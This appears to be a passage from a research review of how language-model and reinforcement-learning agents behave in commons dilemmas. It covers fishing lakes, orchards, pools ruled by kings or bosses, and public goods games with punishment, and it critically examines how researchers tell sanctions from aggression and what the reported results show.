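When the goal was total return, the programs assigned some agents to clean permanently, and those agents lost reward with every shot. When the goal was maximin, the coding agent added an explicit way of sharing the work in all four runs, though nothing in its instructions suggested one. In three runs this was a rota, in which each agent adds its number to the number of shifts completed, and the last digit of the sum determines its job. If 0 and 1 mean cleaning, agents 0 and 1 clean in the first shift, agents 9 and 0 in the second, and every agent cleans for two shifts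 in ten. In the fourth run, all the agents switched together between cleaning and eating, depending on how dirty the river was.

Fairness lowered the Gemini programs' total return by about 1 per cent and the Sonnet programs' by about 18 per cent. Gallego attributes the larger loss to Sonnet having more difficulty writing complicated coordination code. In Gathering, a simpler apple game in which no agent has to do unpaid work, programs written for total return alone already had equality scores of 0.96 to 0.98. A designer therefore has to ask for fairness mainly when the game requires some agent to do unpaid work. But the program sets the rota, so no agent could refuse its shift. Gallego therefore describes the rota as a solution to a scheduling problem, without the conflict of interest that makes Cleanup a dilemma.

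### Bosses and kings

In most of these experiments, the members of a group had equal powers. Borah varied their powers in the shared-pool game described earlier, in which four language-model agents draw on a pool of 120 dollars that doubles after each round. The design follows a laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. In the symmetric game, four citizens choose at the same time, and each may take up to 30 dollars a round. In the boss game, the boss sees what the three workers have taken before choosing, but has the same limit. In a third game, a king also chooses last but may take everything left. In a fourth, the king first tells the peasants the size of the pool and may lie about it.

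Borah ran each model five times per game, for up to twelve rounds. GPT-5, playing all four roles, produced these averages:

| Game | Runs that survived | Rounds survived | Total payoff | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four citizens | 5 of 5 | 12 | 925 | 1.000 |
| Boss | 5 of 5 | 12 | 942 | 0.938 |
| King | 0 of 5 | 3.8 | 185 | 0.952 |
| King who may lie | 0 of 5 | 2.8 | 178 | 0.876 |

With only five runs per condition, a true survival rate of 45 per cent would still produce five collapses about one time in twenty. But the contrast between the symmetric game and the king game is hard to attribute to chance. If the king made no difference and the runs were independent, then given five survivals and five collapses in total, the probability that all the survivals would occur in the symmetric game is 1 in 252.

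The boss game shows how a commons can be both stable and unequal. Borah's averages closely fit a game in which the boss took the full 30 dollars every round and the workers took nine each until the last round, when everyone took 30. The boss would then have earned about 293 and each worker about 216. The equality score is still 0.94 because a quarter of whatever stays in the pool counts towards each agent's payoff, regardless of who left it there. The score would be about 0.77 if it were computed on the amounts taken.

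Peasants as well as kings seem to have contributed to some of the collapses. GPT-5's kings took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 70 per cent of their decisions, and its peasants did so in 64 per cent. Borah found that the peasants often reasoned that restraint was futile when the king could take the rest. Workers under a boss, who did not have this worry, overused the pool in only 8 per cent of their decisions, about what one would expect if they held back until the final round. The threat of a king taking without limit seems to have been enough to make agents abandon restraint, even though they had cooperated in every symmetric run.

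The kings were also greedier than people in the same position. In the first round, GPT-5's kings took 25.80 dollars on average, compared with 18.16 for the 19 human kings in the laboratory. The human game lasted a single round, so the human kings had no future harvests to protect, while GPT-5's had eleven more. (Borah also reports that the human peasants left 13.41 dollars in the pool for the king, which is impossible, since three peasants with a limit of 30 dollars each must leave at least 30. The figure would make sense as the amount each peasant left untaken.)

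The word "king" might encourage a model to act like a tyrant. Borah repeated the game with neutral role names and found no meaningful change, but tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the word may still affect GPT-5. Groups of GPT-4o agents survived all five runs in which a king had unlimited power. Their kings took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 63 per cent of their decisions, but their peasants almost never did. These groups had an equality score of 0.960, compared with 0.952 for the GPT-5 groups that destroyed the pool every time.

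## Punishment and how to tell it from aggression

The peasants in Borah's game could respond to a greedy king only by taking more themselves. In Harvest and Cleanup, agents can hurt one another directly with a beam, which researchers often call punishment. But an agent may fire at a neighbour either because the neighbour has just stripped a patch of apples or to take the patch for itself. The game's log records both hits the same way, but only the first kind gives the neighbour a reason to leave some apples next time.

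### Four tests of a sanction

A sanction is a harm that one agent imposes on another because of what the other did, and that makes such conduct less attractive. In a commons game, this suggests four things to check:

- Target: the hits land on overharvesters (or, in Cleanup, on agents that never clean) more often than random fire would.
- Trigger: the overharvesting itself sets off the hit. An agent that has just stripped a patch draws more fire than it would have drawn in the same place without doing so.
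- Cost: the punisher gives something up, and benefits only if the target behaves better later.
- Effect: the target overharvests less afterwards.

An agent can fail the cost test by making a profit and still be a punisher. A traffic warden, for example, imposes sanctions for a salary. But when an agent profits, a simpler explanation remains open, that it wanted the profit and would have hit anyone to get it.

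Three other kinds of behaviour can pass for sanctions in a summary of a game:

| Behaviour | Usual target | Trigger | Cost to the user | Target's later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Overharvesters | Overharvesting | Pays now, may gain later | Overharvests less |
| Removing a rival | Whoever is near the apples | Scarce apples | Gains the rival's share | Harvests as before, or stays away |
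| Retaliation | Whoever hit the user earlier | The earlier hit | Varies | Fires less, or fires back |
| Antisocial punishment | Cooperators | Restraint or contribution | Pays | Cooperates less |

Looking at which agents get hit is not enough to tell punishment from aggression, because the two often have the same targets. The agent that strips a patch of apples is usually also the one closest to it, so an agent that attacks only to remove rivals will still hit many overharvesters.

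### How selective a beam has to be

Suppose that overharvesting brings an agent *g* more reward than restraint does, and that a hit costs it *L*. Let *q*₁ be the probability of a hit if the agent overharvests, and *q*₀ the probability if it holds back. Overharvesting stops paying when

*L*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) > *g*.

The difference in brackets measures how well the punishers distinguish agents that overharvest from agents that hold back. If they fire at random, the difference is zero, and no penalty deters overharvesting, however large it is. If they mostly hit agents that hold back, the difference is negative, and the beam gives agents another reason to overharvest.

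For an agent deciding whether to eat the last apple in a patch, *g* is 1. The fining beam takes 50 from its target, so fines deter the agent if overharvesting raises the probability of a hit by more than 2 percentage points. The time-out beam takes no reward directly but removes its target for 25 steps. An agent that gathers 60 apples in 1,000 steps would miss about 1.5 apples in that time, so overharvesting would have to raise the probability of a hit by about 67 points. Time-outs therefore deter overharvesting only if they usually follow it and rarely follow restraint.

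The agents in the 2017 commons game could hardly have singled out particular offenders, because they couldn't tell one another apart. They tended to fire when apples were scarce, which fits removing rivals better than punishing them. The recovery that followed is not evidence that any target learned restraint.

The fining beam does better on the cost test, because firing it lowers the user's reward by 1 and removes no competitor. A purely selfish agent has reason to fire it only if doing so changes how the target behaves later. The envious agents of Hughes and colleagues punished others for being ahead, so they policed overharvesting only because overharvesters tend to be ahead. A researcher could distinguish envy from punishment of overharvesting by adding an agent that gets ahead by picking from a dense patch without slowing the patch's growth. An envious agent would fine the added agent,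 but one that punishes only overharvesting would not.

### What researchers need to record

A count of hits is enough to calculate the peace measure, but all four tests need more data. The target test requires a record of which agents were in range of each shot, as well as which one was hit, because an agent surrounded by overharvesters will hit them even if it fires at random. The trigger test requires a record of what each possible target did over the preceding steps, such as how many apples it ate and how many remained nearby. It also requires knowing whether the target had recently fired at the shooter, which would suggest retaliation.

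Testing whether a hit left the shooter worse off means comparing its harvest after the hit with its harvest in similar situations where it did not fire. If the shooter walks straight into the target's patch and eats, it makes up for what it lost by firing.

The effect test is the hardest, because an agent that has just stripped a patch may stop overharvesting only because nothing is left there. Researchers can compare hits with near misses on agents that were behaving the same way beforehand. If agents show more restraint after a hit, the hit probably caused the difference. With learning agents, the change may also appear only over many episodes, as the penalties alter the policy. Researchers can then switch the beam off after training and see whether restraint lasts. If it disappears at once, the agents were responding to the immediate threat of being hit, or the beam was keeping harvesters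 off the map.

### People who pay to punish

The standard human benchmark comes from a public goods game that Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives the rules. Four people play ten rounds together. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the other three gain 1.2 between them. In the version with punishment, players then see everyone's contributions and can assign penalty points, each of which costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target.

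Without punishment, people typically contribute about half their tokens at first and then give less and less. Teo puts the human contribution in the final round at 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it, citing Herrmann and colleagues and an earlier paper by Ernst Fehr and Gächter, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002).

It is puzzling that people punish at all, because a member can gain more by leaving the punishing to someone else. Suppose three members each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes none. Each member receives 24 from the pot, so the fourth ends with 44 and the others with 24. The fourth gained 12 by holding back, so five penalty points, which take away 15, are enough to make free-riding unprofitable. If one member pays 5 tokens for those points and the free-rider contributes everything in the next round, each of the other three gets 8 tokens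 more than before. The punisher comes out 3 ahead, while the two who did not punish come out 8 ahead.

Punishing is therefore also a contribution to a public good, and people can free-ride on those who punish, which researchers call the second-order free-rider problem. The problem is worse when people won't meet again, because the punisher then pays 5 and gets nothing back. Fehr and Gächter regrouped their participants after every round to create this situation, and people still paid to punish, which is why their paper's title calls the punishment altruistic.

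However, Herrmann and colleagues found that some participants punished people who had contributed a lot, and that the amount of this antisocial punishment varied widely between societies. Teo suggests that it can be understood as retaliation by punished free-riders against the likely punishers. In the formula above, such punishment reduces *q*₁ − *q*₀ and can cancel the effect of punishing free-riders. The gain of twelve tokens therefore depends on the group. Teo's round-by-round human data for the game come from 96 people in St Gallen, and a comparison with a group that punished its contributors more often would look different.

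### Learning agents that punish at a profit

Learning agents face the same second-order problem. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, tested several possible solutions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their game has no shared stock, but the four tests are easy to apply because every action is clearly either cooperative or not. Groups of five agents trained for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each experiment twenty times.

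After every round, agents decide whether to punish. In direct punishment, each player judges its own partner. In third-party punishment, two agents from outside the pair judge one player each. Every agent also has a public reputation, which changes as follows:

| Action | Change in reputation |
|---|---|
| Cooperating | +1 |
| Defecting | −1 |
| Punishing a defector | +2 |
| Punishing a cooperator | −3 |

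In some conditions, agents can choose their partners for an episode based on these reputations. The chosen agent can't refuse, and a popular agent plays more rounds than others. This could help make up for what punishers lose by punishing, if a good reputation attracts good partners.

Punishing takes 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's two schemes, a punisher that hits a defector then receives either 7 or 12, so it has a net loss of 3 under the first scheme and a net gain of 2 under the second.

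When punishing a defector lowered the punisher's reward by 3, no population learned to punish, and all of them ended in defection, including those whose agents could choose partners by reputation. Every population learned to cooperate when the designers removed the second-order problem by making punishment raise the punisher's reward by 2.

The experiment does not establish that learning agents never punish at a loss. It tested only two settings for how punishing affects the punisher's own reward, and in the one where the punisher lost reward, it lost as much as the target. In the public goods game, people give up one token to destroy three of the target's, and a Harvest agent with a fining beam gives up 1 unit to destroy 50. Agents might learn to punish when they lose less than the target, if punishing changed their partners' behaviour quickly enough.

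Under the losing scheme, the share of punishments that fell on defectors eventually reached 100 per cent because no cooperators were left to punish. The agents had also nearly stopped punishing. Punishment accuracy therefore needs to be reported alongside the number of punishments and the share of possible targets who were defectors.

### More cooperation, less reward

The remaining results of Dasgupta and Musolesi all come from the scheme with the profit. Third-party punishment produced somewhat more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two combined produced the most, in the fewest episodes. Total reward ran the other way:

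| Punishment available | Final cooperation | Final total reward | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest | Highest | Widespread early, then gone |
| Third-party | Higher | Lower | Never disappears |
| Both | Highest | Lowest | Never disappears |

The reward values explain much of this. When an agent punishes a defector, it gains 2 and the target loses 3, so the group loses 1. When it punishes a cooperator, it loses 10 and the target loses 3, so the group loses 13, as much as it would lose from thirteen punishments of defectors. A population that cooperates a little more but keeps punishing the wrong agents can easily end up with less reward, and where both kinds of punishment are available, agents have twice as many chances to punish the wrong target.

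Agents with direct punishment at first often punished cooperators, which discouraged cooperation, and defection stayed common. From about episode 140 they learned that punishing a defector increased their reward, and the many defectors gave them plenty of opportunities to learn this. Cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350. By episode 475 they punished less than agents in any other population, because few defectors remained and they had learned not to punish cooperators.

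But about a tenth of the agents kept defecting. Agents rewarded for punishing defectors gain nothing from punishing cooperators, so punishment declines as defectors become rarer. In populations without partner selection, cooperation continued to rise and fall slightly as free-riding returned and was punished again.

Third-party punishers were initially more accurate in choosing whom to punish, and cooperation spread quickly. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that, because it spread so quickly, the punishers may have seen too few defectors to learn to identify them reliably.

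Reputation helped less than one might expect. Agents learned to pick cooperative partners in nearly every case, but they did not generally prefer punishers to non-punishers. Only the populations with direct punishment came to favour agents that punished defectors. When agents could see reputations while deciding whether to punish, defection took over. Dasgupta and Musolesi infer that punishment works better when it responds to what the target has just done than when it responds to the target's long record. This supports the trigger test, because an agent with a bad record has no reason to improve if it gets punished whatever it does now.

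### Practising on a pointless rule

If agents become good enforcers through practice, extra rules might help them even when the rules serve no other purpose. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied this in a game where agents forage for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acts after a delay, so agents have trouble connecting the damage with the berry that caused it. When eating the poisonous berry is taboo, other agents punish any agent that eats it, which helps agents learn to avoid it.

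The researchers then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. This pointless rule helped agents learn to punish violations and obey the taboos faster and more steadily than they did with the useful taboo alone, and they did better in the middle stages of learning.

Dasgupta and Musolesi, who discuss this experiment, report that agents also punished innocent agents less often. They say the extra rule helps because it makes the system of norms more legible. With more taboos, agents presumably see more violations and have more chances to learn what follows from punishing one. Dasgupta and Musolesi's own third-party punishers seem to have lacked such chances.

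As they also point out, the berry game is not a social dilemma. Berries are plentiful, and an agent that avoids poison helps itself. Punishment there corrects a mistake that harms the target, whereas an overharvester in a commons benefits from overharvesting. The game had a fixed population of twelve agents, and its enforcers had an incentive much like the bounty that Dasgupta and Musolesi modelled on it for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The experiment is good evidence about how agents learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for enforcing it, but weaker evidence about why an agent would enforce a rule when doing so leaves it worse off.

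In both studies the designers decide which acts deserve punishment. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2023), Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues let the agents learn this from one another. Each agent can see every sanction in the group, trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the others disapprove of, and has a built-in motivation to punish in line with that prediction. Shared norms emerged in groups of these agents, and the researchers studied when the norms benefited the group. Because the agents are motivated to agree with one another, a group could also settle on enforcing a useless norm, like the taboo on the harmless berry.

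### Gossip and aim in Harvest

In Wu's reputation experiment, also set in the orchard, an agent that fires the time-out beam at another in good standing damages its own reputation, but firing at one with a negative reputation neither harms the shooter's reputation nor earns it a reward.

Wu compared three ways of sharing the opinions behind these reputations. Agents either kept their opinions private, averaged them with those of agents within five squares (the local condition), or averaged them with everyone's. To see whether agents aimed at offenders, Wu measured punishment accuracy, the share of hits that landed on agents with a negative reputation. Accuracy was lowest in the baseline, where reputation played no part in training, and highest when everyone shared opinions. The local and private conditions fell in between, at similar levels.

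This is one of the few attempts to measure a beam's target directly, and it supports the view that agents with reputations fired more selectively. Three features of the measure weaken it as evidence of sanctioning.

An agent can get a negative reputation without overharvesting. Under Wu's rules, an observer that sees no apples nearby gives a bad mark to every agent in view, regardless of who ate the apples. An agent that wanders into an area without apples can therefore lose its good standing and become a permitted target.

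Some of the rise in accuracy may also come from how Wu defines accuracy. Each agent sees others in colours that reflect its own opinion of them, but the measure uses the population's average opinion. An agent with private opinions may fire only at those it has seen misbehave and still score badly if the others disagree with its opinion of them. Once all agents share opinions, each agent's view is close to the average, so the same habit of firing at agents it dislikes scores higher.

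The agents have a strong incentive to shoot only those in bad standing, whether or not this improves anyone's conduct, because it protects their own reputation, which is their largest source of reward. Wu adds each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward at every step. The best groups gathered a little over 110 apples per agent. If an episode has 1,000 steps, as the sustainability scores suggest, that is about 0.11 per step from apples, compared with up to 1 from reputation.

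Wu likens the beam to altruistic punishment, because the shooter gives up time it could spend eating and receives no direct reward. But the time-out also removes a competitor for the apples, so the shooter may eventually gain more than it gave up. The sacrifice would have been clearer if the beam had taken reward from its target instead of removing it from play.

The effect on targets is also doubtful. When opinions reached everyone, the groups gathered the most apples and had the highest sustainability, but they divided the harvest less equally. Local gossip kept most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality. Wu suggests that with global sharing, all the others could recognize an agent with a bad reputation, which exposed it to repeated time-outs and may have kept it from recovering. If so, the time-outs excluded offenders rather than correcting them. Plotting each target's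 reputation after its first few time-outs would help settle this.

In Wu's second game, the reputation reward sustained cooperation without any beam. Fifteen agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma in randomly drawn groups of five. With reputation they cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, and without it they consistently defected. Defecting in this game gains exactly 1, whatever the others do, but a habitual defector among cooperators would see its reputation fall from near 1 to near −1, a loss of about 2 per round. This loss is the penalty, and no agent gives up any reward to impose it. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, agents could see reputations but got no reward for having a good one, and with reputation alone they all defected.

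### Language models with the power to fine

Teo tested whether the option to punish raises language models' contributions as it does people's. The models came from Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All are much smaller than the leading models of 2026. They played the public goods game described above, with the same prices for punishment.

The targeting slope in the last column is how much the punishment an agent receives changes with each extra token it contributes. The slope should be negative if punishment falls on free-riders.

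| Players | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Targeting slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | |
| Qwen 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

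With punishment, contributions fell at every model size, whereas people's contributions rose by twelve tokens. Part of this gap reflects different starting points. People's contributions had dropped to 3.0 tokens without punishment, so they could rise by 17, while the 32B model, which had the most room of the six models, could have gained only 11.99. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

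Three of the models punished antisocially, giving more penalty points to those who contributed more. At 1.5B, if the slope is in points, each token contributed brought about 1.9 tokens of extra penalties, in addition to the 0.6 tokens lost by contributing it. The 32B model gave more penalty points to those who contributed less. Its slope of −0.25 means that contributing one more token saved about 0.75 tokens in penalties, slightly more than the 0.6 lost. On average, its agents' punishment made contributing worthwhile, but they did not contribute more.

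The prompts may explain why. Teo says the appendix reproduces every prompt the agents received. None of the prompts that ask for a contribution mentions that the other agents can punish afterwards. These prompts list past contributions and earnings, so a punished agent might at most notice that it had earned less than expected. An agent can't be deterred by a penalty it doesn't know about. People in the laboratory know about the punishment stage before they decide, so the threat can deter them even when nobody carries it out.

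Teo also tested for retaliation by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was near zero at every size, between −0.13 and 0.12, and Teo concludes that the models do not retaliate as people do. But the printed punishment prompt shows only the current round's contributions, not the penalties the agent has received. If the agents didn't know they had been punished, a correlation near zero is what one would expect, and it doesn't show how the models would behave if they did know.

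Some of the antisocial punishment appeared in the first round, before anyone had punished anybody, so it wasn't retaliation. The first-round slopes were 1.41 at 1.5B and 1.04 at 14B. Teo describes these agents as reflexively targeting whoever contributed most conspicuously. The 7B model doesn't fit this account, because its first-round slope was prosocial (−0.54) and it turned antisocial only later. Teo treats the slopes as secondary and in need of replication, because they change direction between model sizes and shift with the wording.

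The wording also affects the main result. Teo called the penalties "deductions" in the comparison above, then tried "fees", "points" and "punishment" with four of the models. No label consistently raised or lowered contributions. With "points", the 14B model's final contribution was 5.92, which was 6.55 lower than in the game without punishment. With "fees", the 7B model contributed 16.03, slightly more than without punishment. The range of −0.25 to −2.32 applies only to "deductions", and the change across all four labels ranges from −6.55 to +0.47. Because the labels had no consistent effect, Teo attributes the lower contributions to the economic cost of the sanction. Testing this would require varying the cost, which stayed the same throughout.

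The program also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it failed to find a number in a model's answer. Teo therefore treats the recorded levels of punishment as lower bounds and thinks the slopes are little affected. But even if the failures are random, false zeros pull a slope towards zero, so the real pattern of targeting may be stronger than the table shows.

More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let language models choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't, then play a public goods game in that group. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, had much more difficulty cooperating than some conventional models. Offering this choice tests whether an agent will risk penalties to join others who contribute, which a compulsory punishment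 stage cannot test. But because the members of the sanctioning group chose to join it, high contributions there may be due as much to who joined as to the penalties.

### Penalties and votes at the lake

GovSim's fishers could not punish one another. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a similar lake where villagers can punish one another, learn from those who are doing well, and vote on a rule for the whole village. Villagers choose how much effort to put into fishing, eat a fixed amount each day, and die if their savings fall below zero. The prompts don't explain how the fish grow back or how effort turns into a catch, so the villagers have to infer this from results.

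The researchers first tried the design with ten simple programmed agents. Each agent inspects a randomly chosen neighbour with some probability, and may punish it if its catch exceeds the village limit. Agents then tend to copy the strategies of those with more savings, so punishment works here largely by making overfishers poorer and therefore less likely to be copied. When the researchers switched punishment off at step 15, cooperation declined faster and the fish ran out sooner. This is a good version of the effect test because it removes punishment from a population that had already been subject to it.

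The comparison between selfish and altruistic agents is harder to interpret because the appendix is inconsistent about which of them punish more. In its text, selfish agents harvest more and punish less, as second-order free-riders would, while altruists harvest less and punish more. In its parameter table, however, altruists punish an offender with a probability between 0 and 0.1, and selfish agents with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The table also sets the cost of punishing at zero, although the model's description requires a positive cost.

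If the table records what the researchers ran, the selfish agents punished far more than the altruistic ones and lost no payoff by doing so. No agent could then free-ride on others' punishing, because there was no loss to avoid. The altruistic groups hardly punished, so their lighter fishing would have to explain why they last longer when fish grow slowly. If the text is right instead, their punishing may have helped. The version that Gupta and colleagues published at a conference in 2026 does not resolve the conflict, because it still describes punishment as reducing the punisher's own payoff and refers readers to the appendix for the parameters.

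For the main experiments, the researchers replaced the programmed agents with seven language models and gave each villager a selfish or altruistic motto, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". A run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the fish ran out or one villager starved. When fish grew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 villages often lasted all 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 villages typically lasted about 30. By round 50, one DeepSeek-R1 village had adopted a rule that set a strict range of effort "with penalties".

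Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out what kept the villages going, using three of the models. The figure for the full system below follows from the other averages they report:

| What the villagers could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither learn from others nor vote | 16.2 |
| Learn from others only | 17.6 |
| Learn from others and vote | about 23 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |

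Voting on a shared rule made the largest difference. Learning from successful neighbours added little on its own. When combined with voting, it seems to have shortened survival, perhaps because the most successful villager at any moment may be the one overfishing.

Punishment was available in all four conditions, so the table can't show whether it helped. Gupta and colleagues say that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different language models, but they switched punishment off only for the programmed agents. The prompt for choosing how hard to fish also doesn't mention that others may punish the villager. A villager may notice that somebody's savings have dropped, but has to guess why. The reported results cover survival, efficiency and the wording of the rules, but not whom the villagers punished or what the punished villagers did the next day.

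## Unable or unwilling

A fine may restrain a fisher that knows its catch is too large, but it does little for one that can't work out what the catch will do to the lake, or for one that would take less if it could count on the others to do the same. In a test by Curvo and colleagues, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini played all five fishers at the GovSim lake. Each took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. The fishers may have selfishly wanted all they could get. They may have divided the lake's 100 tons of fish by five without seeing that only 50 tons could safely be caught. Or each may have expected the others to take 20 tons, in which case holding back would have saved very little. The catches alone fit all three explanations, so it helps to work out what a selfish fisher that understood the lake would have done.

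### The selfish fisher's best plan

Suppose an agent cares only about its own catch over twelve months, and its four partners each take ten tons every month whatever happens. The lake starts with 100 tons. If the agent takes 60 in the first month, the lake is empty and it ends the year with 60 tons. If it takes ten, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and it faces the same choice the next month. An agent that takes ten tons a month for eleven months and 60 in the twelfth ends the year with 170, and no other plan brings in more.

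Each ton the agent takes above ten leaves one ton fewer to double, so the next month starts with two tons fewer. The partners still take their 40, and the agent bears the whole loss. Even in month eleven, an agent that takes ten tons and then 60 the next month gets 70, compared with 60 if it clears the lake immediately. Restraint is therefore in the agent's own interest until the final month. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini's fishers did very badly for themselves, with 20 tons each for the year, and their early collapse does not necessarily show that they were selfish.

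The calculation assumes that the agent values next month's fish as much as this month's and is sure that next month will come. If the chance of another month is *p*, waiting one month yields an expected 10 + 60*p* tons, which is more than the 60 tons available now only when *p* is above five-sixths. An agent that is sure of next month but heavily discounts its fish also has reason to take the 60 tons now.

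To time a large final catch, the agent must also know which month is the last, and GovSim's fishers don't. Their prompt includes the goal of optimising income "in the long run over many months" but not the fact that the simulation stops after twelve. A fisher that follows the prompt therefore has good reason to keep the lake stocked.

Announcing the last month could make matters worse if the partners were selfish too. If all five fishers try to clear the lake in month twelve, each gets about 20 tons. A fisher who holds back in month eleven then gets 10 + 20 = 30 tons over the two months, while one who acts before the others can take 60. Each fisher therefore has a reason to act a month early, and the same reasoning carries back to the first month. Selfish, far-sighted agents who knew the end date and expected everyone else to reason the same way might therefore empty the lake at once.

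The answer changes again if the partners help repair the damage. Suppose that whenever the agent takes 20 tons, all five fishers take only six each the following month so that the lake refills. By alternating between 20 and six, the agent collects 156 tons over the year and each partner gets 96, and the lake never collapses. Each fisher would have had 120 if all five had taken ten every month. A sufficiently skilled selfish agent may therefore leave a healthy lake and an unequal division, which is better evidence of selfishness than an empty lake in month one.

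A group can also fail just because its members expect each other to overfish. If the other four are about to take 20 tons each, an agent that takes ten leaves ten tons in the water, which double to 20. An equal share of those brings its total to 14 tons, compared with 20 if it had taken as much as the others. Five fishers with the same motives and the same understanding of the lake can therefore all do well by holding back if they expect restraint from each other, but each does better by overfishing if it expects the others to.

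### GovSim's results in 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim on the leading models of early 2024, with the same model playing all five agents. They count fifteen models, though their tables cover sixteen. Each model had five runs in each of the three scenarios. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted twelve months:

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | All runs | Average months survived |
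|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 40 | 53.3 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 80 | 0 | 46.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| The other eleven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most of the models ruined the resource in the first month or two. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it in eight of fifteen runs.

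Piatti and colleagues suggest that the failures may come from an inability to simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions. The selfish fisher's calculation partly supports this, since groups that collapsed in month one collected only 20 tons per agent. The differences between scenarios are also evidence against a fixed level of greed, because all three share the same mathematics, though a role such as factory owner might still prompt greedier choices than a shepherd's. The researchers think the lake may be easier because it involves only fish, whereas the pasture involves both grass and sheep. That doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus did better on the pasture than at the lake.

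### Knowing the limit and using it

To find out which abilities mattered, Piatti and colleagues gave the models four tests of 150 questions each. In one, the model must work out how much of the resource will remain next month if every agent takes a given amount. In another, it must work out the most each agent can take without shrinking the stock, and is told to assume that all take the same amount. The third test has the same question without the assumption. In the last, the model says how much it would take this month, with no conversation and no later rounds.

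The researchers treat the version without the assumption as a test of forming beliefs about others. They report a correlation of 0.83 between this ability and survival time in their introduction, but an *R*² of 0.82 in their main text, which would make the correlation about 0.91. The link is strong either way. However, a model can answer the question without predicting what any particular neighbour will do, by inferring an equal split from "each fisherman" and dividing. Asking for a forecast of each neighbour's next catch, and comparing it with the actual catch, would come closer to testing beliefs.

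The correlation also runs across models that differ in almost everything. Stronger models tend to be better at arithmetic, at reading instructions and at negotiating, so any of these could explain why they last longer. The results for individual models are more informative:

| Model and scenario | Finds the limit, told to assume equal shares | Finds the limit, not told | Chooses a sustainable amount | Runs that survived |
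|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lake | 97% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, lake | 100% | 76% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, lake | 9% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, pasture | 100% | 94% | 13% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus, river | 100% | 99% | 10% | 0% |

Haiku could hardly ever find the limit, so inability is enough to explain its collapses. Llama-3-70B found it every time under the equal-shares assumption, but almost never chose a sustainable catch when asked how much it wanted. It could do the arithmetic, but apparently either didn't apply it to its own decision or applied it and took more anyway. Claude 3 Opus had nearly the same scores for the pasture and the river, yet its groups usually saved one and always ruined the other, for reasons these tests did not measure.

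Some of the low scores may be unreliable. In the river version of the first test, models must predict how polluted the river will be, but the printed scoring formula gives the amount of clean water left. If the researchers used that formula as printed, a model that answered correctly would usually have been marked wrong.

### What talking changed

If groups collapse because they can't coordinate, they should collapse sooner without conversation. Piatti and colleagues tried removing it with the four models that had survived more than a tenth of their runs. They give the reduction in over-usage from conversation as 21 per cent in the introduction and 22 per cent in the main text. The appendix figures show an average difference of 21 percentage points. The over-usage score's absolute level has no clear meaning, so the direction of the change is a safer finding than its size.

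Survival time gives a weaker result. Silent groups lasted about one month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.109). Silent groups lasted longer in five of the twelve combinations of model and scenario, talking groups lasted longer in five, and there was no difference in two. At the lake, GPT-4o survived all twelve months with or without conversation. On the river, its average survival fell from 9.2 months to 2.4 when the agents couldn't talk.

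The transcripts show agents trying to coordinate. GPT-4-turbo classified 62 per cent of their remarks as negotiation, such as proposing a common limit or seeking agreement, according to the appendix (54 per cent according to the main text). A human annotator agreed with the model's finer categories only 72 per cent of the time. Agents usually settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

Conversation can also spread a misunderstanding. In one excerpt, the fishers have just caught 49 tons and left 51, enough to refill the lake. But John warns that they are "cutting it close", and Kate proposes a joint limit of 40. These fishers are willing and able to coordinate, but they coordinate on a needlessly small catch.

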